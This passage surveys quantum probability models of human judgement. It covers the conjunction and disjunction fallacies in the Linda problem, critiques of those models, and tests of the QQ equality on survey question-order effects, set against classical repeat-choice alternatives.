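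The same reasoning covers any number of questions that share one set of axes. Each answer corresponds to some of those axes, and its probability is the sum of the squared amplitudes on them. The squared amplitudes are never negative and add up to 1 across all the axes, so they form a classical probability function. Lüders' rule drops the axes that conflict with an accepted answer and rescales the rest, as conditional probability does. Classical probability is therefore the special case of quantum probability in which all questions are compatible. The projectors for compatible questions commute, meaning that the order in which they are applied makes no difference. Some classical texts use "incompatible" for events that cannot both happen, but here it means that two questions do not share a set of axes. A person can be both a feminist and a bank teller, even though the quantum model treats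 the two questions as incompatible.

Busemeyer and colleagues argue that treating questions as incompatible saves mental effort. In their example, the feminism question involves eight combinations of features, and a question about work involves another eight, from four professions and two levels of salary. A person who wanted a belief about every combination of the two sets would need 8 × 8 = 64 dimensions. Treating the questions as incompatible takes only eight, because the person describes the same state vector with one set of axes for feminism and a rotated set for work. However, the person then can't consider both questions at once.

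Becoming certain about one question also makes the person uncertain about the other. In the plane, suppose the person accepts that Linda is a feminist and then that she is not a bank teller. The state vector now lies along the 170° axis, 40° from the "feminist" line, so the probability of "feminist" has fallen from 1 to cos² 40° = 0.59.

Taken literally, this would make people forget their own conclusions. They would also start their next judgement from the "feminist" axis after judging "feminist and bank teller". Busemeyer and colleagues think it more plausible that people return to the story before each new judgement, which resets the state vector. That is reasonable, but the postulates do not specify when people reset, so a modeller has to decide this for each experiment.

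The modeller also has to decide which questions are compatible. Pothos and Busemeyer suggest asking whether settling one question would interfere with thinking about the other. Busemeyer and colleagues expect people to treat two questions as compatible when they have enough experience of the combinations or see the joint frequencies in a table. They cite a 2008 study by Nilsson in which conjunction errors disappeared after direct training on pairs of events.

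Familiarity does not always prevent the error, however. In a 2004 study by Tentori and colleagues, people thought a Scandinavian was more likely to have both blond hair and blue eyes than to have blond hair. In their 2022 review, Pothos and Busemeyer suggest that people mistakenly treat the questions about hair and eye colour as incompatible, perhaps because that takes less effort. This explanation is circular if the conjunction error is the only sign of incompatibility, but incompatible questions should also produce order effects, which can be tested separately.

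Order effects are also compatible with classical probability if the first answer changes the person's probability function. But Busemeyer and Trueblood observe that Kolmogorov's theory has no principle for relating the probabilities in one experiment to those in another. Quantum theory provides one, because it uses a single state vector for all the questions and relates their axes by fixed angles. In the plane, the angles 30° and 80° determine every probability for both questions in both orders. Context-dependent judgements depart only from a classical scheme with one unchanging probability function, although *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* calls them "categorical departures from the classical scheme". The quantum model's advantage, if the data support it, is that it restricts how the probabilities can change.

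### The mathematics without the physics

Quantum models of judgement use state vectors, projectors, Born's rule and Lüders' rule from quantum theory. Some also use the equations for how a state vector rotates over time. None of them requires particles or any quantum process in the brain. *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme* (Huang, Epping and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as the use of quantum probability rules in models of cognition "without the physics".

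Some researchers propose quantum physical processes in the brain, including Stuart Hameroff for consciousness and Karl Pribram for memory. Busemeyer and colleagues set this work aside, and Pothos and Busemeyer describe themselves as agnostic about it. *On Interpretational Questions for Quantum-Like Modeling of Social Lasing* uses the term "quantum-like" for models that apply the mathematics outside physics, to distinguish them from proposals about physical quantum processes in the brain.

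A brain that works by classical physics could still produce judgements that fit the quantum rules. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* describes work by Peter beim Graben and Harald Atmanspacher on classical systems, such as neural networks, whose measurements cannot tell some of the underlying states apart. They showed that such a system can have incompatible properties even though every part obeys classical physics. Evidence for a quantum model of judgement is therefore not evidence that the brain relies on quantum physics. The success of quantum theory in physics is a good reason to trust that the mathematics is consistent, but only experiments on people can show whether it describes human judgement.

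According to Busemeyer and colleagues, the physicist Niels Bohr took the idea of incompatibility, which he called complementarity, from the psychologist William James. Bohr thought quantum ideas might help to explain human thinking, but he never built a formal model.

Such models began to appear in the 1990s. Pothos and Busemeyer credit Aerts and Aerts (1995), *Applications of quantum statistics in psychological studies of decision processes*, with the idea that a decision creates an answer from the question and its context, instead of revealing one that already exists. In *Quantum theory and human perception of the macro-world*, Diederik Aerts, a Brussels physicist, traces his interest to the late 1970s, when he was puzzled that standard quantum theory could not describe separate objects, although everyday life is full of them.

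In 1998 Robert Bordley compared how quantum mechanics and human judgement violate the rules for compound probabilities, and in 1999 Andrei Khrennikov extended the mathematics to cognitive and social phenomena. Busemeyer, Wang and Townsend suggested in 2006 that the disjunction effect was a form of interference. A special issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* in 2009 brought the approach to more researchers who worked with experimental data. It included an article by Riccardo Franco that explained the conjunction fallacy by interference between incompatible questions. Franco then developed the 2011 model with Busemeyer, Pothos and Trueblood, which applies the five postulates to the conjunction and disjunction fallacies.

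## The quantum model of probability judgement errors

The five postulates give the probability of accepting one answer and then another, but they do not specify which question a person considers first. In the invented example with Linda, the conjunction error appears only if the person considers feminism first. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore add the psychological assumption that people start with whichever event seems more likely.

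### Starting with the likelier event

Busemeyer and colleagues assume that people usually consider the likelier event first. One reason they give is that the likelier event fits the story better, so it comes to mind sooner. They also point out that people tend to ask questions they expect to answer with "yes", and that in some theories of inference people look at the most important cue first. They make an exception when one event could cause the other, and assume that people then consider the cause first. For example, people judging whether the cigarette tax will rise and teenage smoking will fall would think about the tax first.

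The rule that people consider the likelier event first can seem circular, because they would have to know which event is likelier before estimating the probability of either. Busemeyer and colleagues answer that a rough ranking is easy and that only the fuller estimate requires the projections. This is plausible, but most conjunction experiments let people choose the order in which they considered the events and did not record it.

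In the model, people judge an "or" statement by working out how likely it is that Linda is neither a feminist nor a bank teller, then subtracting the result from 1. They again consider the likelier of the two statements first, which is now "not a bank teller" rather than "not a feminist". They therefore start with the job when they judge "or", but with feminism when they judge "and".

### How interference produces the two fallacies

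Write ψ for the state vector, F and B for the projectors onto "feminist" and "bank teller", and F′ and B′ for the projectors onto the opposite answers. The bars ‖ ‖ stand for length, and the projector written nearest to ψ acts first. Then

P(bank teller) = ‖Bψ‖²

P(feminist, then bank teller) = ‖BFψ‖²

The state vector is the sum of its "feminist" and "not a feminist" parts, so Bψ = BFψ + BF′ψ. Squaring the lengths gives

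‖Bψ‖² = ‖BFψ‖² + ‖BF′ψ‖² + δ

where δ is the interference term. It is negative when BFψ and BF′ψ point in broadly opposite directions. A conjunction fallacy means that ‖BFψ‖² is larger than ‖Bψ‖². This happens exactly when δ is negative and larger in size than ‖BF′ψ‖². In the example, ‖BF′ψ‖² is 0.15 and δ is −0.43. Together they take 0.28 off the 0.31 for "feminist, then bank teller" and leave 0.03 for "bank teller".

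The explanation therefore depends on the sign and size of δ. The interference terms for "bank teller" and "not a bank teller" cancel, so one of them must be negative unless both are zero. Busemeyer and colleagues argue that the "bank teller" term is negative, because negative interference makes that answer less likely and the story makes Linda an unlikely bank teller. They add that, for many people, the features that suggest a feminist bank teller may be negatively correlated with those that suggest a non-feminist one.

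This argument is suggestive at best. An event can be unlikely without interference, as "bank teller" was in the compatible version of the example, where its probability was also 0.03. Incompatible questions can interfere positively too. If the "bank teller" axis lay 50° from the state vector on the side away from "feminist", "bank teller" would have probability 0.41, and "feminist, then bank teller" only 0.75 × cos² 80° = 0.02. Incompatibility makes the conjunction fallacy possible, but whether it occurs depends on the layout of the axes, which nobody measured independently of the judgements.

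The disjunction fallacy follows in the same way, with the opposite answers. The model's probability for "feminist or bank teller" is

1 − ‖F′B′ψ‖²

and the probability of "feminist" is 1 − ‖F′ψ‖². "Or" therefore comes out lower than "feminist" when ‖F′B′ψ‖² is larger than ‖F′ψ‖², which means that people find "not a bank teller, then not a feminist" likelier than "not a feminist". Splitting the state vector by job this time gives

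‖F′ψ‖² = ‖F′B′ψ‖² + ‖F′Bψ‖² + δ′

In the example, "not a bank teller" has probability 0.97 and its axis is 50° from the "not a feminist" axis, so ‖F′B′ψ‖² = 0.97 × 0.41 = 0.40. The full equation is 0.25 = 0.40 + 0.02 − 0.17. "Feminist or bank teller" therefore has probability 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, which is less than the 0.75 for "feminist". If people began with "not a feminist", "feminist or bank teller" would have probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.41 = 0.90 and there would be no error.

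The example now covers all four of the statements that Morier and Borgida used:

| Statement about Linda | Planar example | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Bank teller | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The order is right, but the exact match at 0.60 is a coincidence because the angles are invented. No choice of angles in a plane reproduces all four averages.

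Busemeyer and colleagues argue that, if both fallacies occur, the model must also make "or" more likely than "and". This conclusion depends on the further premise that Linda is more likely to be a feminist in some other job than to be neither a feminist nor a bank teller. The premise is reasonable for Linda, but the postulates and the likelier-first rule do not guarantee it. With the "feminist" axis at 20° and the "bank teller" axis at 40°, the model gives 0.88 for "feminist", 0.78 for "and", 0.64 for "or" and 0.59 for "bank teller". Both fallacies occur, but "and" is more likely than "or".

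### Limits on the size of the errors

Some predictions hold whatever the angles, the number of dimensions or the state vector. Call the likelier event L and the unlikelier one U. The probability of the conjunction is

P(L, then U) = P(L) × P(U given L)

and the second factor cannot exceed 1, so "and" can never be likelier than L. By the same reasoning, "or" can never be less likely than U. The gap between the two events therefore limits the size of either error, and two equally likely events should produce none.

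Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen's 1991 averages are within this limit. In their mixed pair, people rated the two events 54 points apart and the conjunction 15 points above the unlikely event. In the other two pairs, the events were 9 and 7 points apart, and the averages showed no conjunction error. Fisk's 2002 averages for "or" also lie between the averages for the two events in all three kinds of pair.

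In an earlier version of the work, Busemeyer and colleagues broke both studies down by experimental condition and counted those with an average error above 0.10:

| Judgement | Conditions | Large errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And", rated after its parts | 36 | 5 | All with U below 0.30 and L above 0.80 |
| "And", rated before its parts | 24 | 7 | All with U below 0.40 and L above 0.70 |
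| "Or", in random order | 18 | 8 | Six with U below 0.30 and L above 0.60 |

This is the pattern the model leads one to expect, but averaging predicts it too, so these results do not favour either account.

Contradictory events distinguish the quantum model from an averaging model. Once a person accepts A, the state vector has no component along "not A". The quantum model therefore gives "A and not A" a probability of exactly 0 and "A or not A" a probability of exactly 1, while an average would fall between the probabilities of A and "not A". Busemeyer and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Wolfe and Reyna in which the conjunction and disjunction fallacies both became much rarer when the events were mutually exclusive, and attribute any remaining errors to random variation.

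*Modeling Human Decision-making* (Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which people accepted "John is tall and John is not tall" when John was of borderline height. They may have been reporting that the vague word "tall" only partly fits John, rather than judging a probability, so the result is not a clean test of the 2011 model.

### Dependence between the events

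The model allows a conjunction fallacy only when accepting the likely event (L) makes the unlikely one (U) more probable. The fallacy requires P(L) × P(U given L) to exceed P(U), and since P(L) is at most 1, P(U given L) must be larger than P(U). In the planar example, accepting that Linda is a feminist raises the probability of "bank teller" from 0.03 to 0.41. To fit Morier and Borgida's averages, it would have to raise that probability from 0.26 to 0.36/0.83 = 0.43.

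Fisk found in 2002 that conjunction errors are generally more frequent when one event makes the other more likely. This agrees with the prediction but is weaker, since the model rules out any systematic error without such a link. The health survey also fits the prediction. On average, people estimated that 18% of the men had had a heart attack, 30% were over the age limit and had had one, and 59% of the men over the age limit had had one.

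It is easy to see why someone would think that older men have more heart attacks, but harder to see why learning that Linda is a feminist should make her *more* likely to work in a bank, as the model requires. Busemeyer and colleagues explain this by saying that people abstract from Linda to feminists in general. For the disjunction, concluding that Linda is not a bank teller must similarly make her seem less likely to be a feminist. In the example, the probability of "feminist" falls from 0.75 to 0.59.

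Because the model is sensitive to dependence, it can also account for the judgements about Joe, the college applicant, that Miyamoto, Gonzalez and Tu reported in 1995. If people consider the shared decision first, they judge the other decision in light of it. They can then judge acceptance by Harvard to be more likely than rejection by Oklahoma if Princeton accepted Joe, but less likely if Texas rejected him. Classical conditional probability also allows this reversal, so the result is evidence against averaging but does not favour the quantum model over classical theory.

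### Where there is a fallacy, there must be an order effect

A conjunction fallacy means that P(L, then U) is larger than P(U). But P(U, then L) can never be larger than P(U), because it is P(U) multiplied by another probability. So P(L, then U) must be larger than P(U, then L), which means that whenever the model produces the fallacy, it also produces an order effect.

Busemeyer and colleagues see this effect in experiments that vary when people rate the conjunction. They suggest that someone who has just rated the unlikely event will use that rating as the first step in judging the conjunction, which reverses the usual order and prevents the error. This fits Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues' finding that the conjunction error was significant only when people rated the conjunction first. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen found a similar difference. The suggestion may also explain why people make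 more errors when they rank statements than when they rate them, since ranking does not require a separate estimate for each event.

However, the suggestion about reusing a rating is an extra assumption, and it overrides the likelier-first rule. It describes a tendency at most, since the average error was still above 0.10 in five of the 36 conditions where people rated the conjunction last. The order in which people rate statements is also only indirect evidence of the order in which they think about the two halves of one statement.

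### Three events and unrelated people

In the model, people again consider three events in order from most to least likely. Adding an unlikely event to a moderately likely one and a likely one multiplies the judged probability by another probability, so the judgement cannot rise. Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues, and later Winman and colleagues, found that adding the unlikely event lowered people's judgements.

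If a second *likely* event is instead added to a pair of one likely and one unlikely event, it comes before the unlikely one in the sequence, so negative interference can make the three events seem likelier than the two. Winman and colleagues observed this in 2010. Averaging also predicts both results.

The quantum model can also produce conjunction errors for statements about two different people, such as "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz", if the two questions are incompatible. Busemeyer and colleagues argue that they are, because people don't know how often feminist women and jazz-playing men occur together and so cannot form beliefs about the combinations. They note that these errors also depend on whether people rate the conjunction first or last.

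This stretches the idea of incompatibility. In physics, measurements on two separate systems are always compatible, and a person who knew of no connection between Linda and Bill could treat the two questions as independent. Negative interference also requires thoughts about a woman who is not a feminist to be negatively correlated with thoughts about a man who plays jazz, a consequence Busemeyer and colleagues accept.

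### Unpacking and the change of sign

When someone describes an event by listing the ways it could happen, the model has people judge each way separately and add the results. For homicide,

P(homicide) = P(acquaintance, then homicide) + P(stranger, then homicide) + δ

The probability of the unpacked description, "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", has only the first two terms. If δ is negative, the unpacked description seems more likely than the plain one, which is how people judged homicide. If δ is positive, the unpacked description seems less likely, which is how people judged "death from pneumonia or other diseases" compared with "death from disease".

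In the planar example, a single set of angles produces opposite effects for the two answers to the bank teller question. Describing "bank teller" as "feminist bank teller or non-feminist bank teller" raises its probability from 0.03 to 0.46, while describing "not a bank teller" in the same way lowers its probability from 0.97 to 0.54.

The model cannot predict the sign of the interference in advance. Busemeyer and colleagues adopt the explanation that Sloman and colleagues gave for the pneumonia result. They interpret positive interference as the mathematical form of that explanation, meaning that the route through pneumonia and the route through the other diseases point in similar directions. The explanation is coherent, but it takes the sign from the psychological account rather than deriving it from the quantum formula.

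### Double errors and conditional probabilities

The model never makes a conjunction more probable than the likelier event, L, so it rules out double conjunction errors, in which people rate a conjunction above both of its parts. Busemeyer and colleagues attribute these errors to random variation, which can push the conjunction's rating above the other two when both events are very likely and the three ratings are close together. In their earlier review of the evidence, pairs of likely events produced double errors about as often as no error, but fewer than half of the responses were double errors, and the average ratings did not show them.

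Random variation explains the double errors about the runner in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment less convincingly, since neither a fast second half nor a mile under 4 minutes seems close to certain for him. A fast second half would explain such a time, which suggests that people were responding to how well the two events fit together.

Hampton (2013), in *Quantum probability and conceptual combination in conjunctions*, raises a related problem from research on categories. People consider a guppy a poor example of a pet and of a fish, but a very good example of a pet fish. Judging category membership is a different task from judging probability, but a sequence of projections cannot produce this pattern because a projection cannot lengthen the vector.

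Like classical probability, the model also requires the conditional probability of U given L to be at least as high as the probability of L and U together, because the second is the first multiplied by P(L). People's judgements in the health survey met this requirement, at 59% for the conditional probability and 30% for the joint probability. Hertwig and colleagues (2008) found no difference between the two kinds of judgement, and concluded that people confuse the questions.

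Miyamoto, Lundell and Tu had tested four stories in 1988. In one the conditional judgement was higher, in another the two were equal, and in the other two the conjunction was higher. The largest violation came from a story about the weather in Seattle, which 150 people judged:

| Judgement | Average |
|---|---|
| Likely event | 0.71 |
| Both events | 0.61 |
| Unlikely event | 0.49 |
| Unlikely event, given the likely one | 0.47 |

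These averages break two of the model's rules. The conjunction is higher than the conditional, and there is a conjunction error even though the likely event does not make the unlikely one more probable. Busemeyer and colleagues reply that the last two figures are nearly equal, so people may have ignored the condition and judged the unlikely event by itself. If they did, the result does not test either rule, but an experiment would have to check how people understood the question.

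### Tentori and Crupi's objection

Tentori and Crupi (2013), in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, argue that existing findings either contradict the quantum approach or give it only limited support. They had worked with Russo on a different account based on inductive confirmation, which is the degree to which a piece of evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. On this account, people rate "feminist and bank teller" highly because the story about Linda is evidence that she is a feminist, and the probability of the added detail matters much less.

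A thought experiment about black shoes separates the two. Almost every woman owns a pair, so a bank teller like Linda is more likely to own black shoes than to be a feminist. But the story gives no evidence about her shoes, so Tentori, Crupi and Russo expected people to judge "bank teller and owns black shoes" less likely than "bank teller and feminist".

Their experiments followed the same plan. In one, people read about someone with a degree in violin and considered whether they were a mountain climber. The added detail was that the person either gave music lessons, which the degree supports, or owned an umbrella, which is more probable but has nothing to do with the degree. People made more conjunction errors when the detail was the music lessons. The researchers concluded that their results were inconsistent with the quantum model.

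Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*, reply that the critics had considered only two-dimensional versions of the model. They construct one with four dimensions, in which shoes and jobs are compatible and share a set of axes:

| Combination | Amplitude | Squared amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Black shoes, bank teller | 0.239 | 0.057 |
| Black shoes, other job | 0.956 | 0.914 |
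| No black shoes, bank teller | 0.120 | 0.014 |
| No black shoes, other job | 0.120 | 0.014 |

"Bank teller" has probability 0.057 + 0.014 = 0.071, and "bank teller and black shoes" has 0.057, so there is no conjunction error. The "feminist" axis is incompatible with these four. It lies in the plane of the first two, at 54° from "black shoes, bank teller". The state vector's component along it is 0.914, so "feminist" has probability 0.836. From there, the probability of "bank teller" is cos² 54° = 0.345, which gives 0.836 × 0.345 = 0.289 for the conjunction. The model therefore reproduces the expected pattern:

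| | Black shoes | Feminist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if Linda is a bank teller | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Probability together with "bank teller" | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The reply shows that the findings do not refute quantum models in general, but not that a quantum model would have predicted them. The result depends on treating shoes as compatible with jobs and feminism as incompatible with them. Busemeyer and colleagues defend the first choice by arguing that people know plenty about women, jobs and black shoes, but concede that the second is "somewhat post hoc" and that their numbers are "somewhat arbitrary". They modelled the other experiments in the same way, with new amplitudes and angles for each. In the model, the feminist axis lies entirely among the combinations with black shoes, so anyone who accepts that Linda is a feminist also becomes certain that she owns black shoes. This is harmless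 here, but it shows how far the example is from a realistic account of what people believe.

They also propose two experiments that could distinguish the accounts. In the first, people rate "bank teller" either before or after the conjunction. The confirmation account predicts that people who have just considered Linda as a bank teller will then ask what feminism adds and make the error. The quantum model predicts fewer errors when "bank teller" comes first, which is what Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues found.

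The second uses tables or nested groups to help people think about all the combinations together. This should make the questions compatible and remove the error, even if the story supports feminism as strongly as before. Several studies have found that such displays greatly reduce conjunction errors. But they also make it obvious that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, so almost any account of the fallacy would predict the same improvement.

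*Quantum principles in psychology* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2013), a response to commentaries, accepts that major empirical challenges remain. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) raises a separate objection about the reciprocity that the simplest quantum models require.

### Franco's model and the Brussels model

The 2011 paper credits two of its main ideas to Franco's 2009 article: that the projectors for "feminist" and "bank teller" give different results in different orders, and that people evaluate the two events in sequence. The 2011 paper presents its rule about which event comes first as the only postulate it adds to standard quantum theory. It also applies the same principles to unpacking and to how mock jurors revise their judgements of guilt.

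In the 2011 model, the state vector represents a person's beliefs about Linda, and the person judges the two parts of the conjunction one after the other. Diederik Aerts's group in Brussels instead uses vectors to represent the concepts *feminist* and *bank teller*, and treats Linda as an item that may or may not belong to each. "Feminist and bank teller" is a new concept whose vector is the sum of the other two, rescaled to length one. People judge Linda against this combined concept in a single step, so there is no order to specify.

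Let a and b be the probabilities that Linda belongs to each concept. The probability for the combined concept is then their plain average plus an interference term. When a + b is greater than 1, as it is for Linda, the formula is

P(combined) = (a + b)/2 + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) cos θ

With Morier and Borgida's averages of 0.83 and 0.26, this becomes 0.545 + 0.355 cos θ. An angle of 121.44° gives the observed 0.36 for "and". Aerts and colleagues use the same combined vector for "or", where an angle of 81.08° gives 0.60.

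These exact fits are a weak test of the model, because a separate angle for each connective lets the formula reproduce any two ratings between 0.19 and 0.90. This range extends above 0.83, so the model allows double conjunction errors, although Aerts and colleagues expect them to be less common than single ones. The Brussels model can also represent Hampton's results on categories. For example, people gave a razor a membership of 0.63 in *weapons*, 0.78 in *tools* and 0.83 in *weapons and tools*, which the 2011 model cannot reproduce. However, the Brussels model's greater range means it lacks the firm predictions that made the 2011 model testable.

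Aerts and colleagues think that people often judge a new concept formed from two others without paying much attention to the word that joins them. They call this emergent reasoning. In one of Hampton's experiments, an olive had a membership of 0.5 in *fruits*, 0.1 in *vegetables* and 0.8 in *fruits or vegetables*. In Aerts and colleagues' own experiment, its membership was 0.56 in *fruits*, 0.63 in *vegetables* and 0.65 in *fruits and vegetables*. The olive fits the combination better than either part, whether the connective is "or" or "and". The model also has a component for judgements that follow ordinary logic, but emergent reasoning is usually dominant.

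Their most specific evidence concerns negations. In classical probability, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) is always zero. When they asked people to judge items against pairs of concepts and their negations, the result was close to one half, whatever the item or the pair. In their model, this happens because the interference terms tend to cancel, leaving the averages. But a person who simply averaged would give the same answer, provided the ratings of B and "not B" add up to 1:

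(a + b)/2 + (a + 1 − b)/2 − a = 1/2

The finding is therefore good evidence that people do not combine these concepts classically, but plain averaging predicts it without any interference.

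## Order effects and the tests that need no fitted parameters

Pollsters can set the order in which people consider two questions, whereas researchers studying conjunctions usually have to guess which half of the statement a person considered first. In September 1997 Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and the same question about Al Gore, with half the sample asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. 50% of respondents called Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. The gap between the two men was 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second.

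David Moore described this poll and three others in a 2002 review of order effects. Wang and Busemeyer used all four to test the quantum model in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (2013). Their figures leave out people who answered neither "yes" nor "no", which raises the ratings of both Clinton and Gore. In the table, question A is about the first name or group in each row.

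| Poll | "Yes" to A, asked first and second | "Yes" to B, asked first and second | Different answers, A first | Different answers, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore: honest? | 53%, 59% | 76%, 67% | 22.1% | 22.5% |
| Gingrich and Dole: honest? | 48%, 41% | 69%, 71% | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| White and black people: do many dislike the other group? | 42%, 54% | 46%, 56% | 17.9% | 19.8% |
| Pete Rose and Joe Jackson: eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | 66%, 54% | 48%, 36% | 34.2% | 19.1% |

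The two ratings moved closer together in the first poll and further apart in the second. Both rose in the third and fell in the fourth. These shifts alone do not favour quantum theory, because any account in which the first question changes what people have in mind allows them. The last two columns give the share of people who said "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. The quantum model requires this share to be the same in both question orders, so comparing the columns tests the model.

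### Deriving the QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer call this requirement the QQ equality, for "quantum question". Let A and B be the projectors onto "yes" to the two questions, A′ and B′ the projectors onto "no", and ψ the state vector. If A comes first, a person can give different answers in two ways:

P(different, A first) = ‖B′Aψ‖² + ‖BA′ψ‖²

The vectors B′Aψ and BA′ψ are at right angles, because one lies in the "no to B" subspace and the other in the "yes to B" subspace. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of their squared lengths is therefore the squared length of their difference. Since A′ = 1 − A and B′ = 1 − B, the difference is simple:

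B′A − BA′ = (A − BA) − (B − BA) = A − B

so that

P(different, A first) = ‖Aψ − Bψ‖²

This is the squared distance between the projections of the state vector onto the two "yes" answers. Starting with B gives ‖Bψ − Aψ‖², which has the same value.

In the planar example with Linda, the "feminist" and "bank teller" axes are 50° apart, and the probability of a different second answer is cos² 40° = 0.587 whatever the first answer was:

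Feminism first: 0.75 × 0.587 + 0.25 × 0.587 = 0.440 + 0.147 = 0.587

Job first: 0.970 × 0.587 + 0.030 × 0.587 = 0.569 + 0.018 = 0.587

The order still matters a good deal. When the job question comes first, the probability of "feminist but not a bank teller" rises from 0.440 to 0.569, and that of "bank teller but not a feminist" falls from 0.147 to 0.018. Both changes are 0.129 in size, so they cancel when the two probabilities are added.

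The derivation uses no particular angle, state or number of dimensions, so there are no parameters to fit. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes that the equality holds in every quantum model based on projections. It does require a procedure in which only the first answer changes the person's state before the second question.

Classical probability does not imply the equality. Wang and Busemeyer point out that a Bayesian model can reproduce any order effect by also conditioning on the event "A came first", but then it places no restriction on how the two orders compare. They argue that Markov models, in which each state of mind leads to the next with fixed probabilities, do not generally satisfy the equality either.

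### Seventy surveys and the exceptions

In the first three polls, the share of respondents who gave different answers to the two questions changed by 0.3, 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points between the orders. With about 440 usable answers in each half of the Clinton poll, the standard error of that difference is nearly 3 points, so a match within 0.3 points is partly luck. Wang and Busemeyer also ran two laboratory experiments, where the differences were 7.6 and 4.3 points. Neither was statistically significant. But with just over 100 people in each group, the standard errors were about 6 and 5 points, so the experiments could have missed a fair-sized violation.

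The baseball poll fails the test badly, with a difference of 15 points that is more than five standard errors from zero. Wang and Busemeyer argue that their model does not apply, because the interviewers gave background on each player just before the question about him. Respondents heard that Rose was ineligible over charges that he gambled on games, and that Jackson was ineligible over charges that he took money to help fix the 1919 World Series. This information, as well as the first answer, therefore changed people's beliefs between the questions. Wang and Busemeyer gave this explanation after the poll had been published, so it is not a prediction.

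*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that one could treat the background as part of each question, in which case the equality should hold for the two longer questions too. But people still remember the background on Rose after they have answered about him, and it can affect how they judge Jackson. Two projections with nothing in between cannot represent this effect. The defence is consistent, but it limits the equality to cases where pollsters add no information during the poll.

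Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, ran a much larger test, using 70 national surveys in the United States, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and two laboratory experiments. Each survey asked a random half of its sample the questions in one order and the other half in the reverse order. For each survey, the researchers calculated how much the order changed the probabilities of "yes to A, no to B" and "no to A, yes to B". The equality requires these two changes to be equal and opposite, as they are for Linda. According to Busemeyer and Wang (2015), the correlation between the changes was −.82, and when plotted against each other they lay close to the predicted line.

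The news service Inside Science reported that the equality held whenever the two questions were asked back to back. It failed in a survey that had a third question between them, as the researchers had expected.

Among the 70 surveys, the evidence comes from those with sizeable order effects. If order has no effect, the share of respondents who answer the two questions differently is trivially the same in both orders, and classical probability is satisfied as well. In the surveys with sizeable effects, the correlation matters more than the number of non-significant results because it shows that large changes in one combination of answers tend to come with opposite changes in the other.

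### Classical models that satisfy the equality

Wang and colleagues took their result as evidence for the quantum nature of human judgement and invited others to find a classical explanation. The simplest candidate is that people sometimes repeat themselves. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a basic version of this idea satisfies the equality exactly. Suppose people say "yes" to A with probability a and to B with probability b when either question comes first. On the second question they repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer as if the question had come first. Then

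P(different answers) = (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

in both orders, because exchanging a and b leaves the formula unchanged. Repetition still produces order effects, since it pulls the rating of the second question towards that of the first. This is the direction in which the ratings of Clinton and Gore moved.

So satisfying the equality does not show that people follow quantum rules. But this basic model cannot account for all the polls. It gives "yes to A, no to B" the probability (1 − r)a(1 − b) in both orders, so the share of each combination of different answers should stay the same, not just their total. In the poll on racial hostility, 1.7% of people who heard the question about white people first said "yes" to that question and "no" to the one about black people. When the order was reversed, 13.8% gave those answers, while the share giving the opposite answers fell from 16.1%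 to 6.0%. These changes are far too large for sampling error, and they nearly cancel, as the quantum model requires.

The basic model also requires the two ratings to shift by equal amounts in opposite directions, but both rose in that poll. Wang and colleagues had considered a repeat-choice model constrained to satisfy the equality. According to Kang, this model predicts order effects proportional to the difference between the two questions' ratings, but the correlation in the data was only .04.

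Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*, answered the challenge with a wider class of repeat-choice models. Some of these imply the equality whatever their parameters, and others make it very likely in advance. They report that the class accounts for the survey data about as well as the quantum model does. They also object to testing classical models on pooled answers, because respondents differ and a test that treats them as alike can reject some of these models even when the models are true. This problem may affect the quantum model less, since Kang proves that if every group in a population satisfies the equality, the population does too, provided that the mix of groups is the same in both orders.

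*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates*, a 2021 paper on classical alternatives, begins with the question of whether such models have to be contrived. In the quantum model, the equality follows from rules that physicists wrote down long before anyone looked at the polls, whereas Kellen and colleagues built their models after seeing the regularity. That is a reason to give the quantum model some credit for the prediction, but it does not show which process produces the answers.

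A clear violation of the equality, with no new information between the questions, would still refute every model based on projections, however many dimensions it has. A good fit counts against classical models in which the strength of the first question's influence depends on which question comes first. For example, a model in which people tend to repeat their first answer violates the equality if they do so more often in one order than in the other. Models of anchoring and adjustment, in which the first answer serves as a starting point for the second, satisfy it only if the biases in the two orders are equal.

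Kang also compares the equality with a criterion from Contextuality-by-Default, a theory that separates the direct influence of one question on another from any further dependence on context. For two yes-or-no questions, there is further dependence only if the share of people who answer the two questions differently changes between orders by more than the combined shifts in the two "yes" rates. When the equality holds, that share doesn't change, so the criterion is never met. Data that fit the quantum prediction perfectly can therefore always be described classically, with the first question directly influencing the second. Even the baseball poll doesn't meet the criterion, since the share changes by 15 points and the combined shifts are 25 points.

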